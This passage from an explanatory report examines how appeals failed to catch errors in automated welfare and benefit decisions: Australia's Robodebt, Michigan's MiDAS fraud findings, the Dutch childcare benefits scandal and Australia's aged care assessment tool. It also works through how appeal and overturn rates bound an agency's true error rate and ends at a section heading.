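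The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017, but this check failed too. Officials at the Department of Social Services initially withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with a false claim that the scheme had changed to meet the concerns. The two departments then cited the Ombudsman's report in defence of the scheme.

Carney's tribunal appointment ended in September 2017, and the government did not renew it. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Now free to speak publicly, Carney published an article in 2018 arguing that the debts had no legal basis. The article helped prompt the Department of Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft delivered in August 2018, the firm concluded that the law did not permit averaging. The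 department paid the bill but never had the draft finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

### Masterton and Amato

A Federal Court judgment, unlike a tribunal ruling, could settle for everyone whether averaging was lawful. Madeleine Masterton applied to the court on 4 February 2019 to challenge her debt, and the department recalculated it five days later. If a recalculation removes a debt, the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a judgment on averaging.

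In March 2019, the head of the department persuaded the Ombudsman to leave a section on legality out of a new report, telling him that the legal position was "not uncertain". On 27 March, government lawyers advised in a draft that Masterton had good prospects of winning, but the department head did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman. The lawyers also recommended getting advice from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, before deciding what to do about the scheme as a whole. Officials took five months to request that advice.

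Deanna Amato brought a second case on 6 June 2019, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September, but the minister responsible for the scheme did not learn of it until 29 October. Another barrister advised in October that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

On 19 November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. On 27 November, the Federal Court made an order in Amato's case, and the government admitted that her debt was unlawful. As Carney explains the law, an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, so a decision based only on it was legally irrational.

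### Refunds and compensation

A class action had begun on the day of the November announcement, which let people share the legal costs as described in the first section. In 2020, the government decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and it settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start. According to the Royal Commission's report, the government repaid 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. The average refund was about 1,960 dollars, close to the 2,000-dollar debt in the first section, which was not worth disputing alone.

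Refunds returned the money but did not make up for the time, fear and hardship. LSJ, a law society journal, reports that the 2020 settlement paid almost 112 million dollars in compensation, which would average less than 300 dollars for each of those 381,000 people. Carney describes a second settlement, reached in 2025, for 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million in compensation. A court approved it in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars in total.

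Compensation could have reduced people's benefits if Centrelink had counted it as income. In September 2026, the government was preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. About 125,000 people would benefit.

The government had budgeted for savings of 4.772 billion dollars. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved 406 million and cost 971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of 565 million before the second settlement. Refusing to correct errors cost the department little while few people objected, but it eventually became expensive for the government.

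### Responsibility and later rulings

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate, then began an inquiry in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It finds that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the 2015 proposal for ministers, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions from its investigation were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and it lacked enough other evidence.

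NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was the minister for social services when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed ministers to be misled, and it had rejected part of his evidence as untrue. Morrison (2026) argued in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that NACC had rejected key findings against him. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that NACC blamed departmental failings for his not realising that the advice was misleading. NACC was deciding whether six people's conduct was corrupt, so its findings do not weaken the case against averaging income.

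To stop departments from hiding adverse rulings again, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level welfare decisions and that departments report them to senior officials. It also recommended a new legal framework for automated decisions and a policy of pausing debt recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations in 2023, some only in principle.

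The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four agencies, including the successor to the Department of Human Services, used tribunal rulings. Most had no agency-wide approach to using the rulings to improve their decisions, and none had published one. The Ombudsman also quoted the judge in the first class action, who said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing them.

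In August 2024, a ruling by the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment, a different method of dividing earnings between fortnights. That October, the department announced that it would review those debts under its own interpretation of the law instead of the tribunal's.

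## Michigan's unemployment fraud findings, and what appeals reveal about error

The Australian government eventually cancelled Robodebt's averaged debts as a class. Michigan, whose unemployment agency had similar problems in the same years, rechecked its fraud findings one at a time, including tens of thousands that nobody had appealed. Its records therefore allow a rare comparison between the errors found through appeals and all the errors in the findings.

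The findings came from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched in October 2013. Carr explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's Auditor General had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

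### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

MiDAS compared claimants' records with their employers' and flagged discrepancies, some of them trivial. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who worked part-time while she received unemployment benefit. She had to report her pay every week but was paid every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment for each week. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures did not match. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

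Other discrepancies came from the software's arithmetic. MiDAS could spread an employee's quarterly wages evenly over 13 weeks, the same averaging Robodebt used but over a shorter period. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described a notice that listed Khadija Cole's earnings as exactly 733.45 dollars in every week from early April to late June 2014. These identical figures were not evidence of what she had earned in any particular week. The agency calculated that it had overpaid her by 362 dollars a week, or 4,706 dollars in all, and added a penalty of 18,824 dollars. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency while going through bankruptcy, so hers is not a clear case of a false accusation.

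A discrepancy is not fraud, which requires intent, and MiDAS had no means of establishing intent. It relied on a questionnaire. According to the court, the process ran like this:

1. The claimant had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online, or 14 days on paper.
2. If no answer came, the system found that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional.
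3. The system sent out notices of the finding, with a bill for the overpayment and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest.
5. If the claimant did not pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

The questionnaire did not explain what the agency suspected, and it no longer warned that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended making the form clearer and having an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but the agency did neither. The firm had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh.

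Staff made some of the findings, but used the same rules as the software. Like Robodebt's false debts, the false findings were not arbitrary.

### Notices that people did not see

By the rule in the first section, people should have appealed these findings, since a demand for 20,000 dollars justifies a lot of trouble even with a modest chance of winning. Yet claimants appealed only about 7 per cent of them. The most likely explanation is that many claimants learned of the accusation too late or not at all, so they never got to decide whether an appeal was worth the trouble.

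MiDAS reviewed several years of past claims and often accused people who had stopped receiving benefits. It posted questionnaires and notices to online accounts that they had no reason to check, or the agency mailed letters to addresses they had left. Michelle Davison gave the agency her new address by telephone in December 2014, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire that had gone to her old one. It sent a new fraud finding to the new address, but she says the letter never arrived. She learned of the debt when the IRS told her that her tax refund had gone to pay it. She filed a late appeal and won in May 2017.

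The Auditor General examined the notices in April 2016. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that he told the agency to explain its accusations better and to gather more information before finding fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that he found poor notice in 2014 had left people unable to appeal in time. The notices mentioned the 30-day limit but not that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, which the court summarised in an earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), the auditor also found that the agency left well over 90 per cent of calls about appeals unanswered.

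Even a prompt reply did not always help. In October 2014 the agency asked Grant Bauserman and his former employer about wages it suspected him of hiding. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals, both answered that he had not worked there at the time. The agency found fraud anyway and demanded $19,910. Bauserman protested within the deadline. The state's hearing office returned the case to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015 before dealing with his protest. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings void, and it later returned his money.

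### Who could still sue

Bauserman sued on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the courts spent years deciding who qualified. People had six months to bring such a claim against the state, but the law did not make clear when that period began. In 2017 the Court of Appeals held that it began with the notice of fraud, which meant Bauserman had sued too late. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that it began when the agency first took someone's property. Bauserman and another plaintiff, Teddy Broe, were therefore in time. Broe had missed his notices because he no longer used his online account. A third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had sued too late.

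The ruling also limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. Someone whose wages the agency had begun to take in February 2015 got nothing from the case, even if the accusation was false, because nobody had sued early enough.

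The state then argued that it could not owe damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The majority held that people can claim money for a breach of the state constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create a right to such damages. The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

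About 3,200 people share the $20 million settlement, according to Bridge Michigan, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said each would receive more than they had lost. Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* reports that about 40,000 people were falsely accused, so roughly 8 per cent got compensation from this case. The state had refunded money to others but paid them nothing for the years they went without it.

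The federal case, *Cahoo*, tested whether people could sue the companies behind the software. Standing in federal court requires an injury fairly traceable to the defendant that a judgment could put right. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG, which managed the project, said that the agency had written all the rules. The court let the claims proceed in 2020. It reasoned that FAST had configured almost the whole system, including the notice templates, and that CSG had done more than give advice. Winning damages requires meeting a higher standard than "fairly traceable."

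The same court later refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class, which left the others to sue for themselves. Suzette Heathcote, who had also received a fraud finding, asked to join the case a month after that refusal, but the court turned her down because the case was nearly four years old. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* It also held two agency supervisors immune, because no earlier case had clearly established that their notices were unlawful. The court stressed that the remaining plaintiffs had time to appeal, since the agency took their money months or years after sending the notices. That gap between notice and seizure had saved Bauserman's claim in the state courts, but here it counted against people who said they had not known there was anything to appeal.

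### Rechecking the findings nobody appealed

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began to recheck the old ones the following year. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), staff were by then reviewing about 50,000 cases. Under that agreement, which settled a separate federal lawsuit, the state suspended collection and committed itself to the review. The final count was higher. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for every finding between October 2013 and August 2015 that nobody had appealed:

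| Unappealed findings | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| Flagged by the computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44 per cent |
| All | 62,784 | 70 per cent |

Michigan's unemployment fraud reversals totaled 43,928, according to the business association SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. A further 4,955 cases had gone through appeals.

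Accounts of MiDAS often cite two other figures, both higher. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system was wrong 93 per cent of the time. That figure came from the agency's first, partial review, which covered 22,427 findings made by the computer alone and none that investigators had handled. If all of those were among the 40,195 in the final count, the agency must have reversed about 75 per cent of the remainder, a lower share than in the first batch.

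The other figure comes from a state audit in February 2016. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed. The other 92 per cent included cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, so the share overturned outright was below 92 per cent. In appeals that did not involve fraud, judges upheld only 21 per cent of the agency's decisions.

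A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed in the recheck could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. For someone overpaid by $1,000, removing the fraud penalty could reduce the debt from $5,000 to $1,000.

In other cases the agency could not prove its accusation. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of the people it cleared may have concealed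 earnings. Freiesleben and colleagues' distinction applies here because the recheck counted findings that the evidence did not justify, a larger group than findings against people who had done nothing wrong. The recheck moved the burden of proof back to the agency, which reversed most of the findings.

It is also hard to say how much the investigators helped. Their error rate was about half that of the computer alone, but the system may have passed them different kinds of case. The investigators still got 44 per cent of their cases wrong, perhaps because they applied the same rules as the computer.

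### What appeals can establish on their own

Most agencies never recheck decisions that nobody has disputed. All an outsider can see is the appeal rate, *a*, and the overturn rate, *r*. If appeal rulings are correct, the true error rate has two parts:

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Here u is the share of unappealed decisions that are wrong. Appeals give no direct information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The error rate therefore lies between a × r, if every unappealed decision is right, and a × r + (1 − a), if every one is wrong.

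In Michigan, people appealed 4,955 of 67,739 findings, so *a* was 7.3 per cent. Suppose, generously, that *r*, the error rate among appealed findings, was the full 92 per cent. From the appeals alone, the overall error rate could then be anywhere from 6.7 to 99.4 per cent. In the recheck, *u*, the error rate among findings that were not appealed, was 70 per cent, which makes the overall rate about 72 per cent. Halving *r* would lower that only to 68 per cent, because so few people appealed.

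In Shavell's ideal system, everyone with a wrong decision appeals and nobody else does, so u is zero and the lower bound is exactly right. Michigan was far from this ideal, because even if every appealed finding was wrong, nine out of ten wrong findings went unappealed.

The overturn rate by itself doesn't show the error rate, because it covers only the people who appealed. Health insurers' appeal figures are easy to misread in the same way. In an invented example of how far the two rates can differ, an agency makes 1,000 findings, 300 of them wrong, and its appeal body never errs.

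| Who appeals | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wrongly accused people | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 50 wrongly and 50 rightly accused | 10% | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 100 rightly accused people | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| All 300 wrongly accused people | 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Everyone | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The overturn rate ranges from 0 to 100 per cent, although the agency's work is identical in every row. The lower bound also varies, but it never exceeds the true error rate of 30 per cent. Each successful appeal identifies one wrong finding among the 1,000, and that finding is wrong regardless of who else appeals. If the people who appeal are unusual, the count of successful appeals will miss more errors, but it cannot include errors that never happened.

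These bounds depend on the appeal rulings being right. The lower bound can be too high if the appeal body overturns sound decisions, and the upper bound can be too low if it upholds wrong ones. A high rate of failed appeals is therefore reassuring only if the appeal body is reliable.

### Testing a declared error rate

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, turn the lower bound into a test that an organisation can fail. They work at Meta and write about software that removes posts. Their paper is theoretical and does not apply the test to any platform's records, including Meta's.

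Suppose a platform removes D posts, F of them wrongly, and reverses R removals after appeals. R cannot exceed F if each reversal applies to a different one of the D removals, and the reviewer applies the same rules to the same evidence and recognises mistakes correctly. Under these conditions, every reversed removal was wrongful, regardless of who appeals or why. R divided by D equals a × r.

Suppose the platform has declared in advance that at most 3 per cent of its removals will be wrong. In the paper's example, it removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7 per cent. Some reversals may not correct mistakes, because the platform restored the post out of goodwill or because the user supplied new evidence. If ε is the share of such reversals, at least (1 − ε) × 47,000 removals were wrong, which exceeds the 30,000 allowed as long as ε is below 36.2 per cent. The platform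 has therefore missed its target unless more than a third of its reversals did not correct a mistake.

The test also works before all the appeals are in, because the number of reversals can only grow. The platform in the example breaches its target once about 64 per cent of its eventual reversals have arrived. A platform that eventually had 150,000 reversals would breach its target once 20 per cent of them had arrived.

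The assumptions are easy to break. If a platform divides its March reversals by its March removals, it will count some reversals of February removals, and the proof no longer holds. The target must apply to the specific group of decisions being tested, and the platform must not derive it from appeal results, or the test will compare a number with itself. "Wrong" here means contrary to the platform's own rules, so removals under a bad rule count as correct. If the software and the reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the reviewers will uphold the mistakes and the test won't detect them.

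Michigan's appeals may not meet these assumptions. The agency said that hearings often brought out facts it had not seen before, and the 92 per cent included dismissals. If the agency had declared a target of 5 per cent, the appeals would have exceeded it, at 6.7 per cent of findings, but that result would not hold if more than about a quarter of those outcomes were not genuine corrections. If it had declared 10 per cent, the test could never have shown that it missed its target, because claimants appealed only 7.3 per cent of the findings. Even if they had won every appeal, the agency would have appeared to be within its target while about 70 per cent of its findings were wrong.

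An organisation might try to fill this gap by comparing reversals with an audit of randomly chosen decisions. Agarwal and colleagues show that checking whether reversals exceed the audit's upper limit on errors cannot detect a decline in the quality of decisions. Suppose an audit finds, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that no more than 20,000 removals were wrong, and the platform sets an alarm to go off if reversals exceed 20,000. Reversals cannot outnumber errors, so the alarm can go off only if there were more than 20,000 errors and the audit's limit was therefore too low. The chance of that is at most 2.5 per cent, however bad the removals are. If errors double and the audit measures the change properly, the limit rises too and the alarm does not go off. The comparison can still expose a faulty audit or faulty records.

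When the test finds nothing, Agarwal and colleagues regard the decisions as unexamined rather than error-free, and want the platform to report only "no contradiction detected". They also want it to publish the share of removals that users were entitled to appeal, since the test cannot detect errors in the rest. This would help where a platform allows few appeals, but the figure would have been misleading in Michigan, because every claimant formally had the right to appeal, including those whose notices went to abandoned accounts.

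European Union rules require platforms to report how accurate their automated removals were, but not to set a target beforehand, so outsiders have no target to compare the results with. A platform that does set a target also controls how many appeals it grants. It can lower the number of reversals by refusing more appeals, without correcting any decision, so fewer reversals don't by themselves show improvement.

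## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: when appeals were heard and lost

An appeal corrects a mistake only if the people deciding it recognise the mistake. In the Netherlands, the tax authority ordered parents to pay back whole years of childcare benefit over small faults in their paperwork. Thousands of people objected and some went to court, where judges upheld such demands because they read the law the same way the tax authority did.

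The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, and parents pay the rest. About 583,000 households receive it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, before checking claims, so parents have often spent the money by the time anyone questions their claim. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, partly for political reasons. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names.

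### What the risk model did and did not do

From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used a risk classification model to choose which claims for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check by hand. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims. Each month it compared new claims and changes to existing ones with those examples, using a few dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. It then gave each claim a score from 0 to 1. In principle, staff checked every claim that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring claims below that.

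One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being foreign raised the score, but not enough on its own to make it high. Foreigners are entitled to the benefit if they live lawfully in the Netherlands, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory.

According to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the odds that the model would select a person of foreign descent were 8.39 times the odds for other people in 2014 and 5.74 times in 2018. If the model had selected 1 in 100 other people, a ratio of 8.39 would mean it selected about 8 in 100 people of foreign descent. These ratios do not isolate the effect of the nationality indicator, since other indicators may also have differed between the groups.

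Staff, not the model, decided who was entitled to benefit and how much anyone had to repay. The benefits office examined their decisions in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. The model had selected almost 93,000 claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The study compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 that other checks had selected, and found no sign that staff treated the model's selections more harshly.

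That result does little to justify using the model. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable, and the study did not assess whether any individual decision was right. Even if every check was equally harsh, the model influenced which families were checked.

Most of the victims seem to have come to the office's attention by some route other than the model. By January 2024, the compensation scheme had recognised about 5,500 of the 80,000 people the model had selected, and by the end of 2025 it had recognised roughly 42,000 parents in total. The office's fraud team, CAF, investigated childcare agencies and could put all of an agency's customers under suspicion. For people of foreign descent, Equinet gives an odds ratio of 16.10 for selection through CAF in 2014, almost twice the figure for the model.

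### From selection to the courtroom

An invented case shows how a small fault could become a large debt. Nadia's childcare costs 12,000 euros a year. She receives 10,000 in benefit and must pay the other 2,000 herself. She reports a change in her childcare hours, and the model selects her claim.

The officials who checked claims could not tell parents why they had been selected, because staff did not see which indicators had produced a score. The data protection authority also struggled to find out how parents were selected. In July 2017 the tax authority told it that nationality was not a criterion for selecting parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete.

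Nadia then gets a letter asking for evidence. In the Eerste Kamer study, 441 of 448 such letters about childcare benefit made clear what to send. In 221 of the 448 cases, parents sent nothing or only part of the evidence, and the office sent a reminder in 71 of those 221. By law, it had to send a reminder and wait for the new deadline to pass before it could stop the benefit. In some procedures, it sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time. Nadia sends her contract and proof that she paid 1,500 of her 2,000 euros, but she can find no record of the last 500, which she paid in cash. She may well not learn that something was missing until the decision arrives.

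The office rules that she was entitled to nothing that year:

| | All-or-nothing reading | Proportional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare costs proved | 11,500 of 12,000 | 11,500 of 12,000 |
| Benefit due | 0 | 9,583 |
| To repay | 10,000 | 417 |

If the same 500 euros is missing in three successive years, she owes 30,000 euros instead of about 1,250.

The office also labelled some people as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could deny them a personal repayment plan. It applied this label in 12 per cent of the childcare claims that the model had selected. In some periods any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label, so under the all-or-nothing reading a missing receipt could create a debt large enough for someone to be treated as having committed misconduct.

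Nadia first files an objection with the office that made the decision. In the study's childcare sample, 67 of 600 applicants objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. The sample deliberately mixed different outcomes, so these shares can't be generalized to all claims, but they suggest that an objection was often worth making. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, said in a debate that parents in CAF cases had waited years for an answer. Nadia's objection fails because the record she needs does not exist, so she goes to court.

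Few people appealed to a court. The 93,000 selected claims led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. Even if every objection was to a decision to reduce or stop a benefit, people disputed only about 6 per cent of those decisions, close to the 7 per cent in Michigan.

### The all-or-nothing reading

A division of the Council of State (Raad van State) is the Netherlands' highest court for most disputes with the government. Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports that this court applied the all-or-nothing reading from 2011 to October 2019.

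The tax authority based this reading on the Childcare Act, as van de Beeten and van de Beeten (2021) explain in *Driemaal is geen scheepsrecht*. It argued roughly that parents are entitled to benefit only for childcare costs they have actually paid, so a parent who cannot prove they paid the full cost is entitled to nothing. The whole advance was therefore an overpayment, which the general law on benefits requires the office to recover. On this view, a judge had no power to consider whether the result was out of proportion to the fault.

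The statute did not clearly say that failing to prove part of a claim cancels the entire entitlement, and the court later adopted a milder reading without any change in the law. The argument that judges should apply a harsh law as written and leave parliament to soften it has some merit, but it is weaker here for both reasons.

In terms of the rule in the first section, Nadia had a great deal at stake but almost no chance of winning in court. A free lawyer or a faster hearing would have made the decision easier to dispute, but she would still have lost. Her defeat would also have made the benefits office look accurate, even under Agarwal and colleagues' test. It would have made it harder for other families to win too, because the Dutch court's rulings, unlike Australia's tribunal rulings on Robodebt, set a precedent for every lower judge.

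### Warnings, reversal and inquiries

In 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded that the benefits office was disproportionately harsh. In March of that year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the office, wrote a memo about CAF 11, a case in which the office had stopped payments to customers of a childcare agency in Eindhoven. She concluded that the office had acted wrongly and advised it to compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020.

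Members of parliament, notably Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers for answers. The broadcaster RTL and the newspaper Trouw investigated jointly and reported suspicions that the office had profiled people with a second nationality on a large scale, according to the technology news site Computable. The politicians and journalists could look for a pattern across many families, which was hard for a judge who had one parent's receipts. A committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former vice-president of the Council of State, then studied CAF 11 and found that the tax authority had worked for years with tunnel vision.

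In October 2019 the court changed its position and held that the office could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved, and had to weigh the parent's interests before demanding money back. Nextens, a tax publisher, noted that the ruling affected hundreds of cases still before the courts. In March 2020 the junior finance minister apologised to parents for biased fraud control and disproportionate rules (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2020).

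In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported on who had known what, and when. It called the affair unprecedented, partly because senior officials and ministers had taken so long to admit what had gone wrong (Brenninkmeijer, 2021). It also criticised parliament for the laws it had passed, and the administrative courts for supporting, for years, harsh treatment that the law did not require. The government resigned in January 2021. That month van Ettekoven (2021), president of the highest administrative court, replied that it was highly unusual for a committee of MPs to judge the court's legal work.

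The Raad van State examined its own conduct, supervised by an outside committee under the rector of Utrecht University. It concluded in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021) that it could and should have abandoned the strict line earlier. This admission is more credible because a court reviewing itself has reason to be lenient. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry into wider fraud policy found that the risk model lacked statistically relevant indicators and had led to unequal treatment.

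### Why compensation is taking so long

After the first inquiry, the government promised 30,000 euros to every parent harmed by the all-or-nothing reading or by excessive fraud control. *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ergin and Palmen, 2025) explains that parents receive the money after a first check, and that officials then assess the whole case to see whether more is due. More than 69,000 people applied, and officials had finished nearly all of these assessments by the end of 2025.

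According to figures published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the total paid by then was just over 1.7 billion euros, an average of about 40,400 euros per recognised parent, which implies roughly 42,000 parents. For 60 per cent of them, the assessment added nothing to the 30,000 euros. The government has also cancelled about 1 billion euros of debts that victims owed to public bodies, according to a parliamentary document on 1848.nl.

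Many parents lost more than this, for example because they lost a home or a job as a result of the debt, and they can claim for their actual losses. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that about 16,000 parents are still waiting for a decision on such a claim. In mid-August the benefits office was working on only 2,770 of these claims.

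Australia could refund most Robodebt payments from its own records, because the calculation was invalid for everyone and the department knew what it had taken. The Dutch scheme has to establish what happened to each family over a decade or more, and how much of it the debt caused. Parents can tell their story to SGH, a foundation that estimates their losses, or list the losses themselves on a government website. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the website can produce an offer within a month and SGH takes three times as long, yet four out of five parents choose SGH.

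The foundation completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. At the current rate, it would complete 4,500 cases in the 15 months from October 2026, when about 10,000 are needed. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary responsible for the scheme and is trying to speed it up.

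The government has also kept changing the scheme. In 2023 the advisory side of the Raad van State warned that extending it to more groups would create further inconsistencies and might cause more delay. Another way to claim, based on an exact calculation of losses, opened in September 2026, and parents already using SGH or the website may switch to it. In October the government proposed a law to clarify the steps and deadlines for municipal support for parents (Enneking 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). The flat payment of 30,000 euros is quick to make but can exceed a family's losses, and press reports of possible overcompensation led to questions in parliament in 2026.

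The group entitled to redress may still grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published an interim judgment in a case brought by the children of one affected mother. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the court held the state had acted unlawfully towards the children themselves, because it could have foreseen that years of repayment demands would harm them.

Parents who are still waiting can do little to force a decision. Normally a Dutch court can set an overdue agency a deadline and make it pay a penalty for each day it is late. In its December ruling, the Raad van State gave the benefits office the standard two weeks for overdue claims, while acknowledging that this was unrealistic, and kept the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027. It reasoned that penalties would not speed up decisions and could make matters worse. It also accepted that this arrangement is hard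 to reconcile with parents' right to effective legal protection, and will reconsider it after that date.

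## Australia's aged care assessment tool: reviewers who cannot change the result

When an older person in Australia objects to the level of home care funding that an algorithm has set, the official reviewing the case can order a new assessment but cannot choose a different level. The new assessment goes through the same algorithm. Dutch judges, by contrast, could have softened the childcare benefit rules years before they did.

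Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing uses an algorithm in its Integrated Assessment Tool software to decide how much government-funded help people get to keep living at home. The algorithm has set funding levels for the Support at Home program since the program began on 1 November 2025, under a new Aged Care Act.

### From the interview to the funding level

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers. Depending on the answers, the assessor also uses some of 11 clinically validated instruments, which include questionnaires and tests of memory and mobility. An algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how soon the funding arrives. An official called an assessment delegate then issues the decision. The funding algorithm follows fixed rules, according to the Australian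 National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, so identical answers should lead to the same level.

The rules are meant to reproduce the estimates of experts, who used people's assessment answers to judge how much support those people would need, as Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains. The article objects that experts disagree about such estimates and that the errors in the 11 instruments compound.

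It is easy to overstate how much errors compound across the 11 instruments. Hardly anyone takes all 11, and a small scoring error matters only if it moves someone across the boundary between two levels. If each instrument were right 95 per cent of the time and the mistakes were independent, a person who did take all 11 would have a 57 per cent chance of every result being right. A more serious complaint in the same article is that nobody has studied how well these assessments predict the services people go on to need.

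### How assessors lost the override

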